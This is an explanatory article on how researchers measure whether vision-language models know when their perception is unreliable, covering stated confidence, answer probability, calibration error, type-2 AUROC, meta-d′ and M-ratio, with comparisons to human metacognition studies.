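# Measuring whether vision-language models know when their perception is unreliable

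## What does it mean for a model to know how well it has seen?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to read charts and forms, describe photographs and look for signs of disease in medical scans. The people who receive these answers often lack the time or means to check them against the image, so they need some sign of whether the model read it correctly. One such sign is the confidence the model reports. Researchers who study this reported confidence borrow many concepts from the psychology of metacognition. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes metacognition as the capacity to monitor, assess and regulate one's own cognitive processes.

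The reports can be badly wrong. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, on 100 photographs of food. For each photograph, the model had to choose the dish's name from four options and state its confidence from 0 to 100. It chose correctly for 99 of the original photographs. When Ferdous darkened them to 15% of their brightness and added noise, it chose correctly for 22, about what guessing would give, but its stated confidence still averaged 87%.

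Qwen2-VL-2B is an older model, but *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) reports much the same result for newer small models. Fauzan and Surya added artificial fog to outdoor scenes until visibility fell to about two metres. Four of their five models then did no better than chance at naming a marked object, though the average stated confidence of those four ranged from 61% to 100%.

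### How a VLM turns an image into an answer

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A connector converts these vectors into the kind the language model uses for words. The language model then uses the converted vectors and the question to produce the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An image of 512 by 512 pixels with patches 16 pixels wide becomes 1,024 vectors. Later reasoning cannot recover a detail that those vectors leave out.

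Some recent models, including Gemma 4 12B and NEO, have no separate encoder. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) compared models with and without one and found that an encoder mainly adds information about layout, which helps most with reading text in images.

Detail can be lost at each step. In the encoder, the loss depends heavily on where the detail falls relative to the patches. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grid2Matrix*, showed models grids of coloured squares and found that squares inside a single patch were easier to recover than squares cut by a patch boundary. The connector then distorts what the encoder passes on. For each image, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, listed the images with the most similar vectors before and after the connector, and found that 40–60% of the entries changed. The patches that lost the most information also predicted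 where models struggled with questions about the image.

Vision-language models lose further detail after the vision encoder. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) used probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors to find out what information the vectors hold. The probes recovered the position of every object from the vision encoders of three models, but never did as well on the language-model layers.

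A vision-language model's encoder can hold much more information about an image than the model reports. In the *Grid2Matrix* experiments, models had to write out each grid as a table of numbers, with one number per colour. With three colours, guessing gets a third of the squares right. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, got 35% of the squares right on a 12 by 12 grid, while a probe on its encoder recovered every square of a 32 by 32 grid. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, since Zhang and colleagues trained it on exactly this task. The models' accuracy also fell along and down the grid, so part of the failure probably comes from losing their place in a long output. Commercial models showed the same collapse at larger sizes. Gemini-3-Flash copied 97% of the 9 by 9 grids without a mistake, but none of the 20 by 20 grids.

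Information can also reach the language model without changing the answer. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of the image that a question was about and selected 83 cases in which the output of Qwen3-VL-8B hardly changed. Probes on the encoders of six models distinguished blurred from clean images 72–79% of the time, but the models' most likely next token changed in only 2–11% of the cases. The low rate for Qwen3-VL-8B is partly a result of how Zhang chose the cases. The other five models' outputs were not used to choose them, and their answers changed almost as rarely.

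How well a model can judge its own perception depends partly on where visual detail is lost. If the encoder drops a detail, the model has little basis for doubt beyond general signs such as blur or darkness. If the encoder keeps the detail but the language model fails to use it, the system still contains information that could support a warning.

### Errors of seeing, of reasoning and of knowledge

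A model can answer a question about an image wrongly because it misread the image, reasoned badly or lacked a fact. Suppose the question is how much higher one bar in a chart is than another. A model that reads 40 as 60 makes an error of seeing, while one that reads both bars correctly but subtracts wrongly makes an error of reasoning. If the question requires knowing what an abbreviation under the chart stands for, a model can read the letters correctly and still fail because it doesn't know, which is an error of knowledge. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) sorts errors of seeing into wrong objects, wrong attributes such as colour or size, wrong spatial relations, wrong counts and misread text.

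Perception is hard to separate from knowledge because a model can answer some questions about a picture from prior knowledge. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) used pictures of everyday things in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. Asking what colour the strawberry in the picture is tests perception, while asking what colour strawberries usually are tests knowledge. With an ordinary red strawberry, both questions have the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the picture.

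*CounterCount* (2026) measured how much this matters for counting. The 16 models it tested counted the parts of familiar subjects correctly in 91.6% of ordinary images. When the images showed an unusual number, accuracy fell to 49.5%, and most of the wrong answers were the usual number. People stayed close to perfect. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) had earlier found a wider gap between people and models, using images of animals with altered numbers of legs. People given up to two seconds to look were correct about 94% of the time, compared with about 2% for the models then available. High accuracy on ordinary images is therefore weak evidence that a model sees well, and high confidence on them is weak evidence that it can judge how well it has seen.

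A single confidence score mixes all these sources. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, removed the figures from mathematical problems that nobody can solve without them and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to answer anyway. Its confidence averaged 0.70, compared with 0.93 when the figures were included. That is remarkably high for questions about a missing image. For some purposes it is enough to know that an answer is likely to be wrong, but someone deciding whether to take a better photograph or ask a better reasoner needs to know whether perception or reasoning failed.

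### Stated confidence and answer probability

Psychologists treat confidence as a judgement that a particular choice is correct. For a VLM, researchers measure it in two main ways.

Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, is the number or phrase a model gives to report how sure it is of its answer. Getting it takes only an extra line in the prompt. Fauzan and Surya had their models answer and then give a number from 0 to 100 on a new line. The method works with any model that produces text, including commercial ones whose makers give no access to the internals. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) similarly asked 19 models to judge whether each portrait was real or AI-made, state their confidence from 0 to 100 and give a one-sentence reason.

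Answer probability, also called internal or token confidence, is the probability that a model's output distribution gives to its own answer. Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could produce. In a multiple-choice test, researchers can read off the probabilities of the option letters and rescale them to add up to one. If A has a probability of 0.60 and the other three options share 0.20, the answer probability of A is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. For longer answers, Ferdous averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. Cacioli (2026) averaged their logarithms instead in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, a study of text-only models.

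The two figures can differ because a model produces them in different ways. The model generates its stated confidence as text, like any other word, and habits from training can determine which number it gives. Ferdous suspects this happened with Qwen2-VL-2B, which gave 90 in almost every case, though a different prompt might have produced more varied numbers. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Qwen3-VL-4B interrupted its reasoning six times with phrases like "wait, let me recheck", reached a wrong answer and reported a confidence of 9 out of 10.

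Answer probability involves no such extra step, but it measures how likely the model is to produce a particular string of words, so a model that is certain it sees a sofa may split its probability between "sofa" and "couch". Cacioli calls it a measure of fluency that reflects more than the quality of the answer. Answer probability can also be high when the answer is plainly wrong. Zhang found images for which three models answered that visible objects were absent, or gave the wrong colours, with an answer probability above 0.99.

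Steyvers and Peters report that in language models, answer probability generally follows correctness more closely than stated confidence does. They still regard stated confidence as the true test of metacognition, because with answer probability, an outside observer infers the uncertainty. Of the two, only stated confidence is available to someone who sees just the model's text.

### Calibration and type-2 sensitivity

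A model's confidence can be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so a well-calibrated model is right on about 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence. Type-2 sensitivity is how well confidence separates a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. In a hypothetical example from Cacioli's paper, Model A has only good calibration and Model B has only good type-2 sensitivity. Model A reports 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time. Model B reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and it is right 80% of the time.

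The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and they then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

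Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the number of answers overall. An ECE of zero is perfect.

All of Model A's answers fall into one bin, with a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.90, so its ECE is zero. Model B's answers fall into two bins. Out of 100 answers, 80 have a confidence of 0.95 and are all right, a gap of 0.05. The other 20 have a confidence of 0.60 and are all wrong, a gap of 0.60. Model B's ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16, so Model A is better by this measure.

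Suppose a user can send doubtful answers to a person for checking. With Model B, the user accepts every answer with confidence above 90% and sends the rest to the checker. All 80 accepted answers are right, and the checker receives all 20 errors. Model A gives its ten errors the same 90% confidence as its correct answers, so no threshold can separate them. The type-2 AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1.0 for Model B and 0.5, or chance, for Model A. A user who has to act on every answer unchecked would still prefer Model A, which is right more often. Model B is more useful when someone can choose which answers to rely on, including when a judge who cannot see the image evaluates a debate between models.

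Model B's calibration is also easy to repair. Anyone who has seen enough of its answers can read 95% as "right" and 60% as "wrong", which brings the ECE to zero without changing any answers. No such reinterpretation works for Model A, because its reports don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Real models can come close to Model A. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, which tested models from 2024 on X-rays of children's wrists, Gemini 1.5 Pro reported a confidence of 90 on 99.4% of the images, and its average confidence was 90.0 for both right and wrong answers. A constant confidence looks well calibrated whenever accuracy happens to be close to it, so good calibration on one set of images doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. Qwen2-VL-2B had an ECE of about 0.09 on Ferdous's clean photographs and 0.65 on the darkest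 ones, because its accuracy fell while its stated confidence barely changed. Ferdous also used the clean photographs to fit a standard correction to the confidence scores. The correction lowered the ECE on those photographs to 0.002 but raised it on the darkest ones from 0.65 to 0.76.

### A functional sense of "knowing"

These measures use the word "know" in a modest sense. A model knows how well it has seen to the extent that some report or signal from it carries information about whether it read the image correctly. Cacioli defines monitoring in language models similarly. It is present if an internal signal distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones, even if the model has no second system that inspects the first. Research on animal metacognition takes a similar approach. Rats wait longer for a food reward when they are more confident in a decision, and researchers can measure the waiting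 without settling what, if anything, the rats experience. The functional definition likewise leaves open whether a VLM is conscious.

By this definition, knowing is a matter of degree, and it depends on which signal is measured and on which images. When Ferdous shrank the photographs to 15% of their size and enlarged them again, Qwen2-VL-2B's answer probability separated right from wrong answers with a type-2 AUROC of 0.95, while its stated confidence scored 0.50, which is chance. That test produced only eight wrong answers, however. On the darkest photographs, which produced 78 wrong answers, answer probability scored only 0.62, too close to chance to separate right from wrong answers reliably.

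A model can also satisfy the definition for the wrong reason. It might report lower confidence on the kinds of questions it often gets wrong, such as counting questions, regardless of the image. Yang and colleagues point out that a model could reach a low ECE by learning its usual success rate at each level of difficulty. Its confidence would then help predict whether its answer was correct, but would not indicate how well it had seen the particular image. To test whether confidence depends on how well the model has seen the image, an experimenter has to keep the question the same and change only the image.

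## How is skill at seeing separated from skill at judging one's own seeing?

Type-2 AUROC is a flawed way to compare observers because an observer that sees better usually scores higher, even if it is no better at judging its own answers. Psychologists found this problem in studies of people and developed a correction based on signal detection theory, a mathematical model of how an observer makes decisions from noisy evidence. The correction gives one number for how well an observer sees and another for how much of the visual evidence its confidence reflects.

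### Noisy evidence and a criterion

Suppose an observer looks at wrist X-rays one at a time and must answer "fracture" or "no fracture" for each. Half show a fracture, and all are about equally hard to read. Signal detection theory assumes that each image produces a single number inside the observer, the strength of the evidence for a fracture. This number varies even between images of the same kind, because the observer's processing is noisy. Over many images, the numbers from broken wrists form one bell curve and those from healthy wrists form another, lower on the scale. The curves overlap, so some healthy wrists produce more evidence of a fracture than some broken ones.

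The observer answers "fracture" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off called the criterion. The hit rate H is the share of broken wrists that the observer calls fractured, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of healthy wrists that the observer calls fractured.

In the standard version of the theory, both curves have the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of measurement. Type-1 sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in that unit. If zero lies midway between them, the curve for broken wrists has its centre at d′/2 and the curve for healthy wrists at −d′/2. The position of the criterion on this scale is c. With Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the two rates are:

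H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The function z reverses Φ and turns a share back into a number of standard deviations. So z(H) equals d′/2 − c, and z(F) equals −d′/2 − c. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) leaves d′, and adding them leaves −2c, which gives the two standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, point out that a single pair of rates is therefore enough to calculate both numbers if the theory's assumptions hold.

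Say the observer examines 1,000 broken wrists and 1,000 healthy ones. It answers "fracture" for 841 of the broken wrists and 159 of the healthy ones, so H is 84.1% and F is 15.9%. Since z(0.841) is 1 and z(0.159) is −1, d′ is 2 and c is 0, which means the observer doesn't lean towards either answer. It is right 84% of the time.

Now suppose someone tells the observer to avoid false alarms, and it raises its criterion to 0.5. The hit rate falls to 69% and the false-alarm rate to 7%. Accuracy drops to 81% even though the observer sees as well as before, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish a shifted criterion from worse perception. The formulas still give a d′ of 2, and only c changes.

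### The type-2 table and its curve

The observer then says whether it is sure of each answer. Psychologists call the judgement about the image the type-1 task and the judgement about the answer the type-2 task.

In signal detection theory, confidence can come from the distance between the evidence and the criterion. Evidence just above the criterion leads to the answer "fracture", but a healthy wrist could easily have produced it. Evidence far above the criterion rarely comes from a healthy wrist. Suppose an ideal observer says "sure" when its evidence is more than one standard deviation from the criterion in either direction. Evidence from broken wrists is centred at 1, so half of the 1,000 broken wrists produce evidence above 1. This means 500 of the 841 hits, or 59%, are sure answers. Evidence from healthy wrists is centred at −1, so it exceeds 1 only when it is more than two standard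 deviations above its centre. This happens for about 23 of the 1,000 healthy wrists, which is 14% of the 159 false alarms. The same percentages apply to correct and incorrect "no fracture" answers.

A second observer gives the same answers to the same images but is worse at telling which answers are wrong. It is sure of 59% of its correct answers and 36% of its wrong ones.

| Observer and answers | Sure | Unsure | Share sure |
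|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer, correct answers | 1,000 | 682 | 59% |
| Ideal observer, errors | 46 | 272 | 14% |
| Second observer, correct answers | 1,000 | 682 | 59% |
| Second observer, errors | 114 | 204 | 36% |

The difference matters to anyone who acts only on the sure answers, because about 4% of the ideal observer's are wrong, compared with 10% of the second observer's.

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call a sure correct answer a type-2 hit and a sure error a type-2 false alarm. When there are more than two levels of confidence, researchers can draw the line between "sure" and "unsure" at each level and calculate the hit and false alarm rates for each line. Suppose the ideal observer rates its confidence from 1 to 4 and moves up a level at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 standard deviations from the criterion. With the strictest line, 37% of its correct answers and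 4% of its errors count as sure. The figures are 59% and 14% with the middle line, and 82% and 42% with the most lenient.

The type-2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the type-2 hit rate against the type-2 false-alarm rate at each confidence threshold. The area under this curve is the type-2 AUROC. If confidence carries no information about whether an answer is correct, the two rates are equal at every threshold, so the curve is a straight diagonal and the area is 0.5.

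The area depends somewhat on how finely the observer reports its confidence, because a coarse scale creates many ties. For the ideal observer, the area is 0.73 with two confidence levels, 0.78 with four and 0.80 with a continuous scale.

### Why better seeing raises type-2 AUROC

The separation between right and wrong answers also grows with d′. The figures below are for ideal observers that differ only in how well they see. They all have no bias, report confidence on a continuous scale and use all their evidence.

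| d′ | Accuracy | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

Fleming and Lau describe an observer whose d′ is zero, so half of its answers are right by luck. Introspection can't separate these from the wrong answers, because nothing in the observer's evidence distinguishes them. As d′ rises, correct answers more often come with strong evidence and errors come mostly from weak evidence near the criterion, so the two become easier to tell apart.

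In the experiments behind the Dunning–Kruger effect, the people who did worst on a test overestimated their results the most. Dunning and Kruger took this to mean that incompetence keeps people from recognizing it. But Fleming and Lau note that people with low d′ should give noisier ratings even if their self-assessment is as good as their evidence allows. They add that one overall rating per person cannot separate poor insight from a general tendency to rate oneself highly.

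The same ambiguity arises in AI research. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) argues that almost all studies of whether language models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones use measures that ignore differences in d′. A model with a higher type-2 AUROC may simply be better at the task.

One way to separate the two skills is to make the observers equally accurate. Experimenters do this with a staircase procedure, which makes the images harder after good performance and easier after bad performance until each person reaches the same accuracy. This works only when the experimenter controls the difficulty, so it can't be used on results from a fixed set of images.

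Another approach, which researchers tried for years, is to treat confidence like a second detection task and calculate a type-2 d′ as z(type-2 hit rate) − z(type-2 false-alarm rate). The formula assumes that the evidence behind correct answers and the evidence behind errors both form bell curves of equal width, but each is a bell curve cut off at the criterion. As a result, type-2 d′ changes with how readily the observer says "sure", even when its evidence stays the same. For the ideal observer with a d′ of 2, type-2 d′ is 1.12 if it says "sure" beyond half a standard deviation from the criterion, 1.30 beyond one, and 1.50 beyond two.

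### Estimating meta-d′ step by step

Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed a different solution. For an ideal observer, d′ and c already determine the shape of the type-2 ROC curves. Researchers can therefore work backwards from an observer's confidence ratings to the d′ that an ideal observer would have needed to produce them. That value is meta-d′. It has the same unit as d′, so the two can be compared directly. Their ratio is the M-ratio:

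M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence ratings reflect all the evidence used to choose the answers. Fleming and Lau interpret a value of 0.7 to mean that 30% of that evidence is lost when confidence is rated.

The second observer from the table shows how the estimation works. The first step uses only its answers, and gives a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. The second step uses only its confidence, which was "sure" on 59% of correct answers and 36% of errors. The third step is to ask what an ideal observer would do at some trial value of meta-d′, written m. If this ideal observer says "sure" when its evidence is more than k standard deviations from a criterion at zero, then:

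share of correct answers it is sure of = Φ(m/2 − k) / Φ(m/2)

share of errors it is sure of = Φ(−m/2 − k) / Φ(−m/2)

Each formula divides the probability of being right (or wrong) with evidence beyond the confidence threshold by the total probability of being right (or wrong). For each m, one value of k makes the ideal observer sure of 59% of its correct answers. That value then determines how many of its errors it would be sure of.

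| Trial value of meta-d′ (m) | Threshold needed (k) | Errors it would be sure of |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 14% |
| 1.5 | 0.85 | 24% |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 48% |
| 0.0 | 0.53 | 59% |

The observed 36% matches the row for 1.0, so the second observer has a meta-d′ of about 1 and an M-ratio of about 0.5. Its sensitivity is 2, but its confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer with a sensitivity of 1.

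The first of two additions needed for real data deals with observers that favour one answer. Maniscalco and Lau keep the ratio of criterion to sensitivity, c/d′, fixed during the fit so that the ideal observer has a comparable bias. If the real observer has a d′ of 3 and a c of 1, an ideal observer with a meta-d′ of 1 gets a criterion of 1/3.

The second addition handles rating scales with several levels. Such a scale has one threshold per step on each side of the criterion, and usually no value of meta-d′ reproduces every rate exactly. A program therefore searches for the meta-d′ and thresholds that make the observed ratings most probable. For each combination of image type, answer and confidence level, it multiplies the number of times the combination occurred by the logarithm of its predicted probability. It looks for the values that give the highest sum of these products, while keeping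 the thresholds in order.

The fit allows separate thresholds for "fracture" and "no fracture", because observers often have different standards for the two. If the ideal observer with a d′ of 2 says "sure" beyond 0.76 for "fracture" but only beyond 1.5 for "no fracture", it is sure on 54% of correct answers and 14% of errors when both answers are pooled. That looks worse than the earlier 59% and 14%, but within each kind of answer its confidence is as informative as before. Meta-d′ treats the difference as a matter of thresholds. Maniscalco and Lau concede that it could also count as a real failure, since an observer with good insight might be expected to use "sure" consistently.

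The method was checked on a simulated observer with a d′ of 2, with extra noise (standard deviation 1) added to the evidence before it reached the confidence judgement. After ten million trials, the fit gave a meta-d′ of 1.07. The second observer's M-ratio of about 0.5 could thus have come from this kind of noise, or from thresholds that drift from one image to the next. Meta-d′ measures how much information confidence has lost but does not identify the cause.

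### Reading an M-ratio

A high M-ratio doesn't make an observer more useful. A third observer with a d′ of 1 and an M-ratio of 1 has the same meta-d′ as the second, 1, so their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well. The third wastes none of its evidence, but it has less evidence and is right only 69% of the time. If each is sure of 59% of its correct answers, 21% of the third's sure answers are wrong, compared with 10% of the second's. The second is therefore the better observer to rely on. The M-ratio is more helpful for deciding what to improve. The second observer could give much better warnings without seeing any better, while the third has to see better first.

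The ratio can also exceed 1 when confidence reflects information that did not affect the answer, for instance when a person notices a mistake just after pressing the button.

The M-ratio divides meta-d′ by d′, so it becomes unstable when d′ is close to zero. An error of 0.2 in meta-d′ changes the M-ratio by 0.1 if d′ is 2, but by 2 if d′ is 0.1. Some researchers use the difference meta-d′ − d′ or the logarithm of the ratio instead. Observers who are nearly always right are also hard to assess, because they make too few errors to compare with their correct answers. For a large comparison of measures in *Measuring metacognition*, Rahnev excluded everyone with an accuracy below 60% or above 95%, and everyone who gave the same answer or the same confidence rating on more than 85% of trials.

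Rahnev tested 17 measures on seven large collections of human data. To test their sensitivity, he altered some of the ratings, lowering confidence by one point on correct answers and raising it by one point on errors. In data from 70 people who each completed 3,000 trials on a four-point scale, the average meta-d′ was 1.14. It fell to 0.98 when he altered 2% of the trials and to 0.72 when he altered 6%. All 17 measures changed in the expected direction, but with small samples the change was hard to tell from chance variation. When he altered 2% of the trials, the measures dropped by an average of 0.35 standard deviations in blocks of 50 trials and by 1.04 in blocks of 400. A study therefore needs hundreds of trials per observer to reliably detect a modest difference in M-ratio.

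Rahnev describes conflicting evidence from earlier work on how fully the M-ratio removes the influence of d′. In one set of experiments, the M-ratio didn't depend on task difficulty, but another analysis found that it correlated with d′ across people. Other work found that it shifts when people use the high or low end of the confidence scale more often. Rahnev concludes that no existing measure is perfect and that the best choice depends on the experiment.

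The method also assumes that all images are about equally hard. If easy and hard images are mixed, an observer can gain type-2 sensitivity just by being less confident on the hard ones, and the M-ratio no longer has its usual meaning. Finally, the standard fit assumes that both bell curves are equally wide. Maniscalco's software page, *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, recommends keeping this assumption for most purposes, because confidence ratings alone cannot distinguish a difference in the curves' widths from a difference in how well the observer judges each kind of answer.

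### How well people judge their own vision

People are the obvious standard of comparison for a model, though they have large gaps in their knowledge of their own vision. Even in simple visual tasks, their confidence usually carries less information than their answers do, so their M-ratios tend to fall below 1. A single human norm would be misleading because the ratio varies with the task, the rating scale and the person. Fleming and Lau cite evidence that the ratio rises during adolescence, and Rahnev found that many measures of metacognition give quite different results for the same person on different days.

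In *How Do Humans Give Confidence?*, Shekhar and Rahnev (2023) looked for the cause of the loss by fitting 14 models of human confidence to three experiments, each with at least 20 people and 1,600 trials per person. In two of the experiments, the best model added noise to the confidence judgement alone, with more noise at higher levels of confidence. In the third, the best model ignored evidence against the chosen answer. A new model that combined the added noise with a shortcut fitted all three experiments better than any of the 14. In this shortcut, people partly base their confidence on how visible the image is, whatever it shows, which works when clear images are also easy to judge but should fail when an image is sharp and misleading.

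Blindsight is the best-known case of seeing without being aware of it. People with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when asked to guess about objects there, they do better than chance, so their d′ is above zero. *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* (Baykan, Mamassian and Schütz, 2026) describes a patient who bet as much money on answers about the blind part of the field as on answers about the intact part. The equal bets show that the patient was equally confident on average in both parts, but not whether the patient bet more when right than when wrong. Fleming and Lau mention that some patients have a hunch that something is there, which can give them better than chance type-2 sensitivity without any experience of seeing. Blindsight therefore separates performance from visual experience more clearly than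 it separates d′ from meta-d′.

A healthy person with a good d′ and a meta-d′ near zero would be a closer match for the second separation. Kolb and Braun reported this for specially designed moving patterns, but Fleming and Lau note that others had difficulty replicating the result.

The blind spot provides firmer evidence that people can misjudge what they have seen. Each eye has a small area with no light receptors, where the optic nerve leaves the retina. People don't notice a hole there because the brain fills it in with the surrounding pattern. In *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*, Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues (2017) tested whether people trust this filled-in pattern less than what they really see. They showed two striped discs, one on each side of where the person was looking, and used shutter glasses so that each disc reached only one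 eye. Some discs had a small patch in the middle with stripes running the other way. Participants had to choose the disc without a patch.

When the patch was visible, people chose correctly on about 99% of trials. In the critical trials, one disc lay over the blind spot and the other was in full view, but both looked continuous. Only the disc over the blind spot could be hiding a patch, so the other was the safer choice. People still preferred the disc over the blind spot, and placing a disc there raised the chance that they would choose it by about 14 percentage points.

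Ehinger and colleagues ran five experiments with 100 people in all to rule out other explanations. People slightly preferred discs on the outer side of each eye's view in general, but this preference was about nine points weaker than the one at the blind spot. When asked to choose the disc with the patch, people leaned towards the fully visible disc, again the opposite of what they should have done. They might also have learned that patches never appeared at the blind spot, but in the last experiment patches never appeared at a comparison location either, and the preference there was still much weaker. Participants only chose between discs and gave no confidence ratings.

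Men and Schütz (2026), in *Filling-in of the foveal rod scotoma and confidence preference for central vision*, compared people's confidence in what they saw at the centre of their view and off to the side. In very dim light, people see only with receptors called rods. The centre of the retina has none, and the brain fills in the gap. Men and Schütz showed 18 people a series of striped discs, some continuous and some with a patch, and asked which of two answers they were more confident about. They tested people in near darkness and at twilight levels, using a projector that stimulated only the rods. People were right about 54% of the central discs, close to guessing, and 92% of the discs at the side. When the disc at the side was continuous, they were still more confident about the central one in 62–69% of trials. When the disc at the side had a patch, they showed no clear preference, although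 their answers about it were far more accurate.

A likely reason is that people get no sign that anything is missing. Baykan and colleagues tested this idea with visible gaps, asking participants to judge lines that were complete, had a piece missing, ran behind another object or were partly illusory. In the experiment most like the blind-spot studies, people were more confident about the complete line in about nine out of ten comparisons and showed no preference among the other three kinds. They were less confident about lines with gaps even when they perceived the line as continuing through the gap. But a visible obstruction doesn't always lower confidence. In *Underestimation of the number of hidden objects*, people comparing numbers of objects were about as confident when part of the scene was hidden as when they could see all of it.

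A vision-language model whose encoder drops a detail may be much like a person who has something in their blind spot. It could match the human M-ratio on clear images and still be too confident about the details its encoder dropped.

People can also be unaware of a bias in their own perception. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, asked people to detect faint striped patterns in visual noise. In some blocks, they also had to imagine the pattern they were looking for. This made them more likely to report a pattern, whether or not there was one, so their criterion moved while their d′ stayed about the same. If they had known about the effect, they could have reported the pattern with less confidence, but their confidence thresholds moved along with the criterion in both experiments, which had 102 and 111 participants. When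 asked at the end how imagining had affected their answers, people showed some awareness of its effect on the task as a whole, but those who were more aware were no better at allowing for it in their confidence on individual trials.

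## What changes when these measures are applied to models instead of people?

To calculate meta-d′, researchers need an observer that sorts items into two kinds and rates its confidence in each choice. A language model can do both, and it can complete 10,000 trials without getting tired. But many questions used to test models have more than two possible answers, and models tend to use only a few points on a confidence scale.

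### Language models on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean gave three models from 2025 three text tasks with two possible answers each. The tasks were to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

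| Task | Model | d′ | meta-d′ | M-ratio | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Positive or negative | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Positive or negative | Mistral Medium | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
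| Speech or writing | Mistral Medium | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing "the" | Mistral Medium | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are below 1, and sampling error cannot explain the gap. Within a task, the M-ratio and the type-2 AUROC mostly rank the models' confidence the same way. The two measures differ more in comparisons across tasks. GPT-5's type-2 AUROC ranges from 0.73 to 0.87, rising and falling with its d′, but its M-ratio hardly changes. Someone who looked only at the type-2 AUROC might conclude that GPT-5 detects its own errors best when it classifies sentiment, although it uses about the same share of its evidence in all three tasks.

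The two measures can give opposite rankings. DeepSeek on the first task has a higher type-2 AUROC than Mistral on the second (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Researchers who test a vision-language model on clear and blurred images face the same problem, because blur usually lowers d′ and the type-2 AUROC falls with it.

The M-ratio can also be reasonably high when the ratings are of little use. Mistral used essentially two of the five confidence levels on the missing-word task. An ideal observer with a d′ of 0.86 would match Mistral's type-2 AUROC of 0.55 if it were sure of 89% of its correct answers and 79% of its errors. With a continuous scale, the same observer would reach about 0.64. The M-ratio corrects for badly placed thresholds, but a person who has only Mistral's ratings cannot move those thresholds.

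These ratios may also be somewhat too high, since the method assumes equal difficulty and real sentences vary.

### What the correction leaves behind

The M-ratio reduces the influence of d′ but doesn't remove it. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (2025), the published version of Rahnev's study of 17 measures, compared people's scores on easy and hard versions of the same visual tasks. On average, the type-2 AUROC was 2.29 standard deviations higher in the easiest condition than in the hardest, and meta-d′ was 2.47 higher. The M-ratio was 0.18 lower, so dividing meta-d′ by d′ overcorrects slightly. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ overcorrects more, with a drop of 0.58.

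Rahnev also recoded people's ratings to make them look generally more or less confident. With the more confident coding, the type-2 AUROC rose by 0.51 standard deviations and the M-ratio by 0.27, while an alternative called meta-noise fell by 0.21. Meta-noise comes from a model of how confidence arises, and estimates the noise that affects the confidence judgement but not the choice. Because the M-ratio and meta-noise err in opposite directions, a difference that appears in both is unlikely to come from general overconfidence. Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as the default.

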